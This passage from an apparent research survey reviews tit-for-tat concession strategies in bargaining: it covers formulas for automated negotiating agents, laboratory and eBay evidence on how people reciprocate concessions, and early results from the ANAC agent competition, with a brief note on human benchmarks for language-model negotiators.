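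Baarslag and colleagues faced this problem when they designed their Nice Tit for Tat Agent. They point out that an opponent's move can be "nice" in two senses: it can cost the opponent something, or it can benefit the agent. The agent's reply can be nice in the same two senses, which makes four ways to reciprocate. Suppose a buyer offers to collect a table instead of having it delivered. This costs the buyer 2 points on some scale of satisfaction and is worth 10 to the seller, who has no van. The seller could return the favour in any of these ways:

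| What the seller matches | Reply measured by the seller's loss | Reply measured by the buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's loss of 2 | Give up 2 points | Make the buyer 2 points better off |
| The seller's gain of 10 | Give up 10 points | Make the buyer 10 points better off |

Baarslag and colleagues chose to have the agent give up as much as it gained, measured by its own preferences. The agent knows those preferences, whereas the other three methods depend on guesses about the opponent's, which the researchers regard as inherently unreliable. The drawback is that the buyer may not recognise the reply as equal. A buyer who thinks of collecting the table as a small favour will be pleasantly surprised by a reply worth 10 points, but one who makes a costly concession that the agent values little will get almost nothing back.

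Lee and Chang simulated the consequences in negotiations over two issues. They paired 26,244 combinations of preferences and allowed up to 200 rounds. When both agents used the absolute rule, each measuring the other's proposals by its own preferences, they reached a deal in only 58% of cases. When at least one agent conceded according to how much time had passed, almost every negotiation ended in a deal. Lee and Chang suggest that a sincere concession may be worth little to the other side, which then concedes little in return, and that the two sides end up punishing each other for a misunderstanding. The deals reached by two agents using the absolute rule were good, averaging about 0.63 for each side on a scale from 0 to 1. If the failures count as zero, the average falls to about 0.37.

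Literal matching has another fault when there are gains to share. An agent that starts from a deal worth 1 to itself, and gives up as much as the opponent offers, will settle for 0.5. Baarslag and colleagues call this "far too nice", because many negotiations have outcomes worth much more than 0.5 to both sides. Their agent aims instead for the Nash point, the outcome at which the product of the two sides' scores is highest. If the opponent has come 70% of the way to that point, the agent does the same from its own side. Suppose the Nash point is worth 0.8 to the agent and the opponent started from an offer worth nothing. An offer worth 0.56 is 70% of the way there, and the agent replies with a proposal worth 0.86 to itself. To locate the Nash point, though, the agent again has to guess the opponent's preferences from the offers so far, and such guesses are unreliable.

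### The last offer

A deadline can make strict matching costly. Suppose a buyer who would pay up to 180 has matched the seller's small concessions and reached 130, while the seller is asking 170. If there is time for another round, the buyer can reasonably hold out. If the seller's offer is the last one before the deadline, refusing it forgoes a gain of 10. A strict matcher refuses anyway, because 170 is worse for it than its own next offer, even though there is no time left to make that offer.

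For this reason, Baarslag and colleagues gave their agent a separate rule for accepting. It accepts any offer better than the one it would make next, and when time is short it also accepts an offer it does not expect the opponent to improve on. An opponent who knows this can hold firm and wait. The agent's threat to hold firm in return therefore weakens as the deadline approaches, and an agent that carefully matches its opponent's moves for most of a negotiation may still give way at the end.

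### A buyer on a clock and a seller who matches

Sierra and colleagues also give formulas for time-dependent tactics. In a simplified form, a buyer who opens at *b* and has a limit of *B* offers

*b* + (*B* − *b*) × (*t*/*T*)^(1/*β*)

at time *t*, where *T* is the deadline. When *β* is 1, the offer rises at a steady rate. When *β* is smaller the buyer holds back until late, and when it is larger the buyer concedes early. In every case the buyer offers the full limit at the deadline.

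Whether this buyer can make a deal with a relative matcher depends on the opening offers. Let the seller open at *s*. Because the product of the offers stays constant, a seller who has just received an offer of *y* is about to ask *sb*/*y*. The seller accepts if *y* is at least that much, which means that *y*² must be at least *sb*. The buyer's highest offer is *B*, so there will be a deal by the deadline only if

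*sb* ≤ *B*².

This condition is also sufficient if *B* is at least the seller's limit and the buyer gets to make the final offer of *B*. This holds even if the buyer is the one who accepts, because the buyer never accepts a price above an offer already planned, and none of those offers exceeds *B*.

Under relative matching, opening offers of 100 and 200 can lead to a deal only if the buyer's limit is at least 141.4. A buyer with a limit of 135 will get no deal, because the seller asks 148.1 in reply to an offer of 135. If the same buyer had opened at 80, the required limit would have been only 126.5 and the talks would have succeeded. A lower opening offer therefore makes agreement easier for the buyer and lowers the price, as long as the seller's limit permits. Against an absolute matcher, a deal requires that the midpoint of the opening offers not exceed the buyer's limit, *B*.

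If the seller concedes on a time-based schedule and the buyer matches those concessions, the condition is reversed, and the seller's lowest price, *S*, must satisfy *S*² ≤ *sb*. Sierra and colleagues print both conditions with the inequality in the opposite direction. The error appears to come from the step in their proof where a buyer compares the seller's price with the buyer's own next offer. A buyer prefers the lower price, but the proof has the buyer accept when the seller's price is higher.

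An example confirms the correction. Suppose the buyer opens at 100, the seller opens at 200, and the seller's limit is 120. The product of the opening offers is 20,000, which is more than 120², or 14,400, so the printed condition does not hold, yet the offers meet at about 141. If the buyer opens at 60 instead, the product is 12,000 and the printed condition holds. But when the seller has come down to 120, a buyer who matches the seller's concessions offers only 100, and there is no deal.

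Two negotiators who concede according to the time left avoid these difficulties. Sierra and colleagues show that if they have the same deadline and their acceptable ranges overlap, they always agree, because each will have reached its limit by then. Matching the other side's concessions protects an agent from conceding alone, but it loses some deals that both sides would have accepted.

### Bargainers who have nothing to reciprocate

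All these rules assume that bargainers move toward each other's offers in steps, but the players in Rubinstein's model agree on the first offer. Ray (2006) notes in *Binding Agreements I* that the model looks like a repeated game but formally is not one. The calculation shows why reciprocity has no role in the model.

Suppose the seller would accept 120 and the buyer would pay 180, both know this, and each round of delay cuts the value of a deal by a tenth. They have 60 to divide. Let *v* be the proposer's share. A player who rejects an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and can expect *v* then, which is worth 0.9*v* now. The current proposer therefore has to offer 0.9*v* and keeps the rest, so *v* = 1 − 0.9*v*, which gives *v* = 1/1.9, or about 53%. If the seller goes first, the price is 151.6 and the buyer accepts it at once. If the buyer goes first, the price is 148.4.

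This calculation doesn't depend on earlier offers. Had the seller opened at 260, the buyer would have rejected it and still offered 148.4. The high opening would have wasted a round, whereas against an absolute matcher it raises the price. A generous offer doesn't earn a generous reply either, because both players consider only what they can get from now on. The costs of delay, however, matter a great deal. Rubinstein proves that when each player pays a fixed amount for every round of delay, and the first proposer pays less, the first proposer gets the entire pie.

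Besides hidden limits, the risk of losing a deal can lead people to haggle in small steps. Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, study bargainers who can break off the talks at any time and take an outside option, such as going to an arbitrator. They assume that a concession improves the other side's outside option, and that taking this option wastes some of the value of an agreement. A large concession may therefore lead the other side to leave and take the improved option. Compte and Jehiel find that rational players must concede gradually to avoid this. A series of small steps from both sides may come from this kind of caution, so it doesn't by itself show that the bargainers are following tit-for-tat.

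### Predictions to test

The formulas do make predictions that separate a matcher from other negotiators. For an agent that follows absolute tit-for-tat over a single price, and has not yet reached its limit, they are:

1. A larger concession brings a larger one in return. If the buyer moves by 20 instead of 10, the seller's next concession is also 10 larger.
2. The agent stops conceding as soon as the other side stops, and resumes as soon as the other side does. It neither bears a grudge nor makes up for the concessions it withheld.
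3. The time left makes no difference. The same sequence of offers brings the same replies with ten rounds to go as with fifty, except perhaps just before the deadline.
4. The final price depends on the opening offers and not on the pace of the concessions. Raising the seller's opening by 10 raises the price by 5, as long as the midpoint stays inside the bargaining zone.
5. Two matchers reach no deal unless one of them makes a concession that the rule does not call for.

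For relative tit-for-tat, the first prediction applies to percentages, and the fourth applies to the square root of the product of the opening offers. A hardliner doesn't fit the first prediction, and a conceder doesn't fit the second.

An agent may also match only part of the other side's concession. Faratin and colleagues describe a seller who gives a time-based rule three times as much weight as imitation. If the time-based rule gives a price of 180 and absolute matching gives 170, this seller asks 177.50. If the buyer concedes an extra 10, the seller comes down by only an extra 2.50. A test should therefore measure how strongly an agent responds, which may be anywhere from not at all to a full match.

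Records of ordinary negotiations can easily suggest reciprocity where there is none. For example, a buyer and a seller may each concede on a fixed schedule, slowly at first and faster towards a shared deadline. The buyer raises the offer by 2, then 6, 10, 14 and 18, and the seller lowers the price by the same amounts. This looks like perfect reciprocity, but each side would have made the same moves if the other had stayed silent. A proposal to split the difference also gives a false appearance of reciprocity.

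Druckman and Harris, in *Alternative models of responsiveness in international negotiation*, fitted competing models to the moves in five arms-control talks and one negotiation over military bases. The models included simple tit-for-tat, a response to the trend in the other side's moves, and a comparison between the two sides' moves. The comparative model had the clearest support. This result shows which pattern of response fits best if the negotiators were responding to each other, but a good fit alone cannot rule out that both sides were following a common timetable.

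*Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, by Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, instead measures how willing an agent is to concede against different types of opponent. A scripted opponent makes the comparison more precise because it can behave identically in two negotiations up to a chosen round and differently afterwards. In this example, the scripted buyer raises its offer by 10 each round, but in the second negotiation it pauses at 120 for two rounds.

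| Round | Buyer keeps conceding | Matching seller | Seller on a clock | Buyer pauses | Matching seller | Seller on a clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 110 | 190 | 190 | 110 | 190 | 190 |
| 3 | 120 | 180 | 180 | 120 | 180 | 180 |
| 4 | 130 | 170 | 170 | 120 | 180 | 170 |
| 5 | 140 | 160 | 160 | 120 | 180 | 160 |
| 6 | 150 | accepts 150 | accepts 150 | 130 | 170 | 150 |

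While the buyer keeps conceding, the two sellers are indistinguishable. The buyer's pause separates them in round 4, when the matcher holds at 180 and the other seller keeps lowering its price. The buyer resumes conceding in round 6 to check that the matcher has been responding and has not just reached its limit. Sierra and colleagues proposed a quick version of this test for use during a negotiation, in which an agent makes a few random offers at the start and examines the replies. If an agent's replies vary between runs, the experimenter has to repeat both scripts many times, and should move the pause to different rounds so that it doesn't coincide with a change in the agent's own timetable.

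## How people answer concessions: laboratory experiments and sales records

Well before Axelrod's tournaments, researchers disagreed about how real bargainers respond to a concession. The psychologist Charles Osgood, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), expected them to respond with concessions of their own. Writing about the Cold War, he proposed that one side begin with small friendly steps and go further as the other side returned them. Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker, in *Bargaining and Group Decision Making* (1960), expected firmness to work better. According to MacMurray and Lawler's *Level-of-Aspiration Theory and Initial Stance in Bargaining* (1986), Siegel and Fouraker reasoned that bargainers who meet a tough opponent lower their hopes and so concede more. By this reasoning, a generous offer should backfire because it encourages the other side to hold out.

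### Firm sellers and soft sellers

MacMurray and Lawler tested Siegel and Fouraker's theory on 84 people, who each played a buyer of iron ore. The buyer's side had already offered $5.00 a ton, and the seller's side had asked for $12.00. Participants thought they were exchanging written offers with someone in another room, but the seller's offers were scripted. Over the first four rounds, the seller lowered its asking price by a total of $1.00 for some buyers and $3.00 for others. From the fifth round on, it matched each of the buyer's concessions.

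During those first four rounds, buyers conceded an average of $1.76 to the soft seller and $1.11 to the firm one. This supports Osgood, but the response was weak. The soft seller conceded $2.00 more than the firm seller but received only 65 cents more in return, about a third of what an absolute matcher would have given.

By the end of the talks, the order had reversed. Buyers had conceded $2.99 to the firm seller and $2.48 to the soft one, which MacMurray and Lawler count as support for Siegel and Fouraker. However, the gap left after four rounds could explain much of the difference. The firm seller was then asking $11.00 and the average buyer was offering $6.11, a gap of $4.89, compared with $2.24 in the soft condition. Since the seller now matched every concession, each side had to cover half of the gap to reach a deal. That would bring the average buyer's total concessions to about $3.56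 with the firm seller and $2.88 with the soft one, whether or not the buyer's hopes had changed. The recorded totals are lower partly because they stop at the buyer's second-to-last offer. MacMurray and Lawler acknowledge that a tough opening must draw more concessions overall if the talks are to succeed.

The timing of the seller's early concessions also mattered. By round four, buyers had conceded an average of $1.71 to sellers who made all of these concessions in the first two rounds and then stopped, but only $1.30 to sellers who spread the same amount evenly or saved it for rounds three and four. A buyer following strict tit-for-tat would concede the same total in each case.

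Druckman, Zechmeister and Solomon (1972), in *Determinants of bargaining behavior in a bilateral monopoly situation*, found a clearer departure from matching. Buyers grew tougher when the seller grew softer during the session, and their concessions did not change when the seller kept conceding at the same rate. This fits Siegel and Fouraker's reasoning better than Osgood's, because a buyer who sees the seller's concessions growing has a reason to wait for the next one.

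### How people treat a matcher

Esser and Komorita (1975), in *Reciprocity and Concession Making in Bargaining*, studied how people respond to an opponent that matches their concessions. According to Pruitt, Crocker and Hanes in *Influence Strategies*, the main comparison was between a scripted opponent that conceded every time the participant did and one that conceded the same total amount in an irregular pattern. Participants conceded more to the matching opponent, so it mattered whether the opponent's concessions followed their own.

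In a companion experiment, also from 1975, Komorita and Esser used four scripted opponents. One matched the participant's concessions, one conceded at every opportunity, one never conceded, and one did the reverse of matching, conceding only when the participant held firm. People conceded most often to the matcher, then to the opponent that always conceded, then to the one that did the reverse of matching, and least often to the one that never conceded.

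This ranking is evidence against Siegel and Fouraker's theory, which implies that a firm opponent should draw the most concessions. It also shows that the participants were not following tit-for-tat themselves. If they had been, they would have conceded every time to the opponent that always conceded, and no other script could have drawn more concessions. They probably didn't because they noticed that each concession they made earned one from the matcher, whereas the opponent that always conceded would have done so anyway.

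Pruitt and colleagues consider whether this is simple conditioning, in which people repeat whatever brings a reward without thinking about the opponent. They doubt it because of a 1984 experiment by McGillicuddy, Pruitt and Syna, in which participants first watched their future opponent bargain. Those who had watched a matcher went on to concede more than those who had watched someone concede rapidly or hardly at all. Watching had brought them no rewards, so they must have formed an opinion of the opponent. Participants rated matchers as stronger than soft bargainers and fairer than tough ones.

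Strict matching may still be harsher than necessary. Pruitt and colleagues conclude from several experiments that returning every concession matters more than punishing every refusal, which favours matching concessions but letting some refusals go unpunished.

These early experiments were small and artificial. In *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023) point out that Esser and Komorita's study and two similar ones had only 16 to 24 participants per condition. The participants exchanged numbers and could not argue for their offers.

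### What a hard line earns and what it costs

*Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) pools 34 studies of negotiations in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A meta-analysis like this can partly make up for small samples in individual studies. It included 135 measurements of how hard and soft strategies affected economic results, and 30 of how they affected feelings and relationships. Hard strategies earned more money than soft ones but left the negotiators on worse terms.

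Hardline negotiators got their best economic results when the two sides could see each other, when the opponent was male, when negotiators were told to maximise their own outcomes, and when they knew the bargaining zone. Softline negotiators did best when they accurately reciprocated the other side's concessions. Hüffmeier and colleagues also expected soft strategies to produce better economic results than hard ones when failure was likely and costly, but the data did not show this.

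The measured economic advantage of a hard line depends on how researchers treat talks that end without a deal. Suppose a hardliner gains 40 in half of all negotiations and nothing in the rest, while a matcher gains 25 every time. The hardliner averages only 20, but a researcher who looks only at completed deals will report 40 for the hardliner and 25 for the matcher. Mertes and colleagues note that negotiation studies often leave out impasses or do not analyse them.

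In their own experiment on impasses, 173 people negotiated by online chat to buy a factory for a pharmaceutical company. The buyer could build a new one for €30 million, and the seller had another offer of €12 million, so the bargaining zone was wide. The two companies had already exchanged offers of €11 million and €31 million. An experimenter played the seller from a script, answered the buyer's arguments, and returned either all or a quarter of each concession for up to six rounds.

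| Share of each concession that the seller returned | Buyers | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| All of it throughout | 43 | 14.0% |
| A quarter for three rounds, then all | 43 | 32.6% |
| All for three rounds, then a quarter | 43 | 30.2% |
| A quarter throughout | 44 | 68.2% |

Small concessions might cause impasses because they leave the buyer with a worse price, or because they break the norm of reciprocity, the shared expectation that people return what they receive. Mertes and colleagues included the two mixed patterns to separate these explanations. The seller gave up a similar amount in both, about €6.6 million when it began with small concessions and €7.3 million when it began with full ones. But the researchers expected buyers to see a breach of the norm only when the small concessions came first. The impasse rates were almost the same, so they concluded that the worse price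 was responsible.

The experiment gives strong evidence that a consistently stingy seller causes more impasses, but weaker evidence about the norm. Both mixed patterns contained three replies worth only a quarter of the buyer's concession, and each time the seller stated the two amounts side by side, so buyers could easily have seen a breach in either pattern. Buyers rated the seller who started with small concessions as more competitive, but Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that this is not direct proof that buyers saw a broken norm. They also say they cannot meaningfully distinguish losing value from being treated unequally in this kind of negotiation. The comparison does show that the order of the concessions made little difference to whether the buyer walked away.

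The order of concessions did affect buyers' anger. It rose and later subsided when the seller began with small concessions and then became generous, but grew over the course of the talks when the seller began generously and then gave less. Buyers who received small concessions also came to suspect that the seller did not want a deal. Statistically, anger and this suspicion accounted for part of the link between small concessions and impasses.

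A buyer who strictly matched concessions would have fared badly against the stingiest seller. If the buyer opened with a concession of €4 million, the seller would return €1 million, the buyer would match that, and the seller would return €250,000. By the sixth round the buyer would be offering about €16.3 million and the seller asking about €29.7 million. The buyer would refuse that asking price, although it was still slightly better than building a new factory. In the experiment, 14 of the 44 buyers who faced this seller reached a deal, so at least some people were willing to trade unequal concessions.

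Many of the others probably turned down a small gain for their company. Once a buyer had conceded more than €4 million in total, this seller's price was below €30 million. But the participants lost no money by refusing, because they received €15 whatever happened. Mertes and colleagues chose a fixed payment to avoid pushing people towards agreement. Buyers with their own money at stake might have walked away less often.

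### When both sides are free to choose

Scripted opponents may behave in ways that people do not, so Nagler, Wilken and colleagues (2018), in *A multilevel approach to the process of concession-making in price negotiations*, analysed talks in which 119 pairs of business students negotiated the price of a custom-built machine. The seller could accept as little as about €3.4 million, and the buyer could pay up to about €4.9 million. Each pair had two hours to agree by chat, and the ten students who made the largest profits each won a €50 flight voucher.

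Nagler and colleagues found no sign that bargainers made larger concessions after the other side made an unusually large one. On a standardised scale where zero means no relationship, the other side's last concession had an effect of 0.03 on the buyer's next concession and 0.01 on the seller's, neither distinguishable from zero. The bargainer's own first offer and the number of concessions already made had effects of around 0.4 to 0.6. People who opened with a more extreme price made larger concessions, and concessions shrank as the talks went on.

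In the same data, sellers tended to make larger concessions on average when their buyers did, with a correlation of 0.23. This looks like reciprocity, but differences in how many offers each pair exchanged could produce the correlation even if neither person was reacting to the other's last move. Pairs that exchanged many offers made smaller concessions on both sides, presumably because they divided a similar distance into more steps.

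The study does not rule out a weak response to the other side's concessions. When one person made two offers in a row, the researchers entered a concession of zero for the other side, which may have made any link between the two sides' concessions harder to detect. Sellers who opened with higher prices responded more to the buyer's concessions. Still, 119 negotiations should have been enough to show whether people matched concessions closely.

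Some forms of reciprocity may also not show up in prices. *Tactical Behavior and Negotiation Outcomes* examined a negotiation where both sides could gain by trading across issues. Negotiators reciprocated each other's competitive and cooperative tactics, but only about 40% of their offers were systematic concessions.

### Twenty-five million listings on eBay

The online marketplace eBay lets sellers add a "Best Offer" button to a fixed-price listing. A buyer can then propose a lower price, which the seller has 48 hours to accept, decline or counter. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, obtained records of more than 88 million such listings, over 25 million of which received offers. In the period they studied, each side could make up to three offers, not counting the listed price.

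Because the items ranged widely in price, the researchers needed a measure of concessions that did not depend on dollars. Send and Serena (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, reanalysed the data and give the formula:

new offer = *γ* × (other side's latest offer) + (1 − *γ*) × (own previous offer).

The number *γ* (gamma) is the share of the remaining gap that the new offer covers. If a seller asks 200, a buyer offers 100, and the seller then comes down to 170, the seller has covered 30 of the 100-point gap, so *γ* is 0.3. Repeating the old price gives a *γ* of 0, and meeting the other side's price gives 1.

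Backus and colleagues found that the more one side conceded by this measure, the more the other side conceded in reply. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, call this "reciprocal gradualism", and it matches the direction of the first tit-for-tat prediction. But a buyer who covers the same share of the gap as the seller did concedes a smaller amount, because the seller's move has already narrowed the gap. After the seller's move to 170, the gap is 70. A buyer who also covers 30% of it adds only 21, while absolute tit-for-tat requires 30, or about 43% of the gap. If the seller had come down to 150, absolute tit-for-tat would have required the buyer to cover the whole remaining gap. People can therefore respond to larger concessions with larger ones while returning much less than they receive.

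Send and Serena also found a limit to this pattern when they looked at how often sellers answered a buyer's first offer by repeating the listed price. Sellers did this in only 1.3% of 6.7 million exchanges in which they made a counteroffer. This figure understates how often sellers hold firm, since they can also decline without naming a price. Sellers were more likely to repeat their price when the buyer's offer was very low, as reciprocity would suggest, but also when it was very high. Send and Serena suggest that sellers who received very high offers saw a soft bargainer and tried to get more, as Siegel and Fouraker's theory would predict.

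The other strong predictor was whether the seller had repeated their price to earlier buyers. Those who had were more likely to do it again. Some sellers seem to hold firm out of habit, so part of what looks like a reaction to a particular buyer is just how the seller usually bargains.

Backus and his co-authors think existing theory does not fully explain these results. Rubinstein's model does not fit the delays and failures on eBay, though models in which one side's limit is hidden from the other can account for many of them. The published version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020) says that no existing model explains why concessions are both gradual and reciprocal. Compte and Jehiel's account of gradual concessions does not fit easily, since eBay has no arbitrator who would reward a buyer for having received a good offer.

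The bargaining did follow theory in other ways. Buyers who chose slower delivery, and so were probably more patient, paid less. Experienced bargainers conceded less, and their opponents conceded more. Neither patience nor experience is a factor in tit-for-tat.

### Splitting the difference

In the eBay data, bargainers often propose a price exactly halfway between their own last offer and the other side's latest one, and the other side is unusually likely to accept it. Backus and Tadelis find that people accept an offer covering 55% of the gap less often than one covering 50%, although the 55% offer gives them a better price.

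In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found the same preference for the midpoint in seven settings: eBay, used-car sales between businesses, injury insurance claims, housing sales, tariff talks between countries, auto rickshaw rides in India, and street haggling on a Spanish television show. The used-car records cover 21,734 negotiations, which typically began with a bid of about $7,400 and a seller's counteroffer of about $8,900. The preference therefore also appears among professional bargainers and for expensive goods.

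Splitting the difference is a different rule from tit-for-tat, even though the two can lead to the same price. If a seller asks 200 and a buyer offers 100, splitting the difference gives 150, and so does absolute matching. The rules diverge if the seller proposes 150 and the buyer, instead of accepting, splits the remaining difference by offering 125. The seller then asks 137.50, and so on. Each concession is half the one before, and the offers converge on about 133.33. The seller, who split first, concedes twice as much in total as the buyer.

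A splitter needs to know only the latest offers, while a matcher needs to know how far the other side has just moved. If the seller is asking 200 and the buyer has just raised an offer to 120, a seller who splits the difference can respond using those two numbers, but one who matches concessions also needs the buyer's previous offer.

| Buyer's previous offer | Buyer's concession | Matching seller asks | Splitting seller asks |
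|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 180 | 160 |
| 115 | 5 | 195 | 160 |

Keniston and colleagues tried to explain splitting the difference with a model in which neither side knows the other's limit. They showed that it can be part of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither side can gain by acting differently and both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the strategies allow it. But the same game has many other equilibria, so the model doesn't predict that people will split the difference. It also doesn't explain why splitting would seem fair. In equilibrium the offers don't reveal the two sides' real limits, so the midpoint between the offers may not divide the real gains equally.

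Their second explanation is based on what bargainers can infer from a refusal alone. Suppose a seller asks 100, and the buyer refuses and offers 50. A buyer who values the item at less than 100 would refuse whatever they believed about the seller, while one who values it at more would accept under at least some beliefs. Keniston and colleagues therefore take 100 as the seller's most optimistic estimate of the buyer's value after the refusal. If the seller then refuses 50, the same reasoning makes 50 the buyer's most optimistic estimate of the seller's limit. Both can now treat the range from 50 to 100 as the possible gains from trade, and 75 divides it equally. To reason this way, they must ignore anything the size of a counteroffer might reveal. They must also treat 100 as the most the buyer would pay, although a buyer willing to pay 120 might refuse 100 in the hope of a better price.

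If people always split the difference between the latest offers, an extreme opening would be very profitable, as it is against a strict matcher. People seem to have some defence against this, since Keniston and colleagues found that sellers were less likely to propose the midpoint after a buyer made an extremely low offer.

### What experiments and sales records can establish

A scripted experiment can show that one person's concession caused another's. MacMurray and Lawler assigned buyers at random to a firm or a soft seller, so the 65-cent difference in the early rounds was probably a response to the seller's behaviour. But pay in their negotiation could range only from $1.00 to $3.80. Backus and Tadelis found that when an eBay item cost less than $50, buyers were more likely to pay the asking price, and sellers were more likely to accept an offer than to haggle. They warn that laboratory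 results with small stakes may not carry over to larger ones. Participants can also notice a script. Many in Mertes and colleagues' experiment recognised the pattern in the seller's concessions, though the researchers excluded only two for suspecting that the seller was not a real participant.

The eBay records cover huge numbers of real buyers spending real money, but nobody assigned the offers at random. Suppose a guitar is listed at $400, a buyer offers $200, and both sides know that similar guitars sell for $300. The seller comes down to $350, the buyer goes up to $250, and they settle on $300. Their concessions match, but each may have been moving towards the market price rather than responding to the other. The earlier example of two bargainers following the same clock has the same problem. More data will not solve it, because millions of such sales would show the same matching concessions,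 which could be mistaken for reciprocity.

Reciprocity can also be hidden when a seller's eagerness to sell affects both the buyer's offer and the seller's reply. Backus and Tadelis found that sellers who list items at multiples of $100 receive first offers 8 to 12 percentage points lower than other sellers. They are also more likely to accept a given discount, and 15 to 25% more likely to sell. Backus and Tadelis think a round price signals that the seller is keen to make a deal. In a simple comparison of offers and replies, these sellers would seem to reward low offers, even if each of them would have conceded more in response to a higher one.

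Send and Serena report an average of only 1.66 offers per negotiation in the full data, so most of the records are also too short to show how a seller responds when the buyer pauses and then resumes conceding.

### How closely people resemble tit-for-tat

People often respond to concessions in the direction tit-for-tat predicts, but they return less than they receive. MacMurray and Lawler's buyers returned about a third of the seller's extra concession, and the students in Nagler and colleagues' study showed no measurable response from one move to the next. In the eBay data, bargainers consistently tended to answer larger concessions with larger ones, though some of this pattern may come from circumstances that affected both sides. When the other side is very generous, people sometimes hold out for more instead of conceding more themselves.

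Time also affects people's offers more than tit-for-tat predicts. In *Effects of extremity of offers and concession rate on the outcomes of bargaining*, Benton, Kelley and Liebling (1972) found that time pressure shifted participants' offers so far that they were proposing terms on the losing side of the range.

Final prices depend heavily on opening offers, as matching predicts. Nagler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies that found an average correlation of about 0.5 between an initial figure, usually the first offer, and the agreed price. This is weak evidence of tit-for-tat, because splitting the difference would produce a similar correlation. So would anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have recently seen.

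People's responses to tit-for-tat also depend on their goals. In prisoner's dilemma experiments that Pruitt and colleagues review, a tit-for-tat partner worked best with players who wanted to maximise their own score. Cooperative players cooperated more with a partner who always cooperated, and tit-for-tat had little success with players who mainly wanted to beat the other side. The average response of a group with mixed goals may therefore not describe any one person in it.

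The useful human benchmark for language-model agents is therefore a partial response that varies with the person, the deadline and the size of the offer. Experimenters can compare people and models directly when they have given both the same task. When they haven't, the human benchmark has to come from other studies. For example, an agent that returns a third of each extra dollar fails a strict test of tit-for-tat, but it reciprocates about as much as the iron-ore buyers did.

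## Competitions between programmed negotiators

Negotiating programs are easier to study than people because researchers can run the same pair hundreds of times and record every offer. Since 2010, researchers have held a yearly contest for such programs, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which is the closest counterpart in bargaining to Axelrod's tournaments.

### The rules of the contest

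*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes the 2011 competition. Eighteen teams each submitted a program and a scenario for the programs to negotiate. The programs negotiated in pairs, taking turns to make offers that covered several issues at once, such as the brand, hard disk and monitor of a laptop. Each program had its own preferences, which gave every possible deal a value between 0 and 1. Each program was given the possible deals, but not their value to the other side. The pair had three minutes, and both scored 0 if they did not agree in time. In some scenarios, deals also lost value as time passed.

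In ANAC, as in Axelrod's tournaments, experts wrote programs without knowing which rivals they would meet, every program played every other, and the highest average score won. But an ANAC match was a single negotiation with one payoff at the end, so the only repetition within it was the exchange of offers. The organisers also stopped programs from storing information between matches, so no program could retaliate in a later match. Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, who always knows whether the partner cooperated, a program in ANAC cannot determine whether the other side gave anything up by making an offer.

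### Measuring how far an agent gives way

In their 2011 classification of negotiation strategies, Baarslag and colleagues introduced a measure called the concession rate. Let *m* be the lowest value, by its own preferences, that an agent asks for at any point in the talks, and let *f* be what it would get from the opponent's favourite deal. The agent's own favourite deal is worth 1. Then

concession rate = (1 − *m*)/(1 − *f*).

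The rate is 0 for an agent that never moves from its favourite deal and 1 for one that offers the opponent's favourite deal. It is capped at 1, even if an agent asks for less than *f*.

One scenario in the 2011 competition, "Nice or Die", had only three possible deals. Each side had a favourite that gave it a score of 1 and the other side 0.16, and the third deal gave both sides 0.3. An agent that offers the equal deal but never the opponent's favourite gives up 0.7 of a possible 0.84, so its concession rate is about 0.83. The measure uses the lowest score an agent demanded instead of its final score because both sides get 0 when talks fail, however much each conceded.

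Baarslag and colleagues measured this rate against two simple opponents, a hardliner that always proposed its favourite deal and a conceder that lowered its demands at a steady rate until the deadline. They tested the seven programs from the 2010 competition and six standard ones, including Simple Nice Tit for Tat, a version of the relative matching formula. The two scenarios were a sale of bicycle parts and a tobacco-control agreement between England and Zimbabwe.

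They sorted the programs into four types: matchers, conceders, inverters and competitors. An inverter is the reverse of a matcher, giving ground to the hardliner but little to the conceder, and a competitor gives little to either. Baarslag and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are arbitrary. These are the results for the 2010 entrants and three of the standard programs:

| Program | Place in 2010 | Rate against conceder | Rate against hardliner | Type |
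|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent K | 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | competitor |
| Yushu | 2 | 0.11 | 0.95 | inverter |
| Nozomi | 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 | competitor |
| IAMhaggler | 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | competitor |
| FSEGA | 5 | 0.33 | 0.76 | inverter |
| IAMcrazyHaggler | 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | competitor |
| Agent Smith | 7 | 0.46 | 1.00 | conceder |
| Simple Nice Tit for Tat | did not enter | 0.42 | 0.01 | matcher |
| Conceder Linear | did not enter | 0.43 | 1.00 | conceder |
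| Boulware | did not enter | 0.14 | 1.00 | inverter |

Simple Nice Tit for Tat was the only matcher. Against the conceder, its concession rate was almost the same as that of Conceder Linear, which concedes according to elapsed time and ignores its opponent. The two differed clearly only against the hardliner.

An agent can be an inverter without reacting to its opponent. Boulware also concedes on a fixed schedule, but makes most of its concessions near the deadline. It concedes little to the conceder because the conceder soon makes an acceptable offer. The hardliner never makes one, so those talks continue until Boulware has conceded everything. A fixed schedule can't produce the matcher's pattern, because an agent following one concedes at least as much in long talks as in short ones, and talks with a hardliner usually last longest. Simple Nice Tit for Tat's low rate against the hardliner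 is therefore good evidence that it was responding to its opponent.

The four highest-placed programs of 2010 all had concession rates of 0.20 or less against the conceder. Baarslag and colleagues conclude that a successful agent should concede little, especially to cooperative opponents, and that tit-for-tat does less well because it doesn't exploit them. The evidence about tit-for-tat is indirect, since no matcher entered that year. Conceding little was also not enough to place well, since IAMcrazyHaggler conceded almost nothing to either opponent and finished sixth out of seven.

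### Nice Tit for Tat in the 2011 competition

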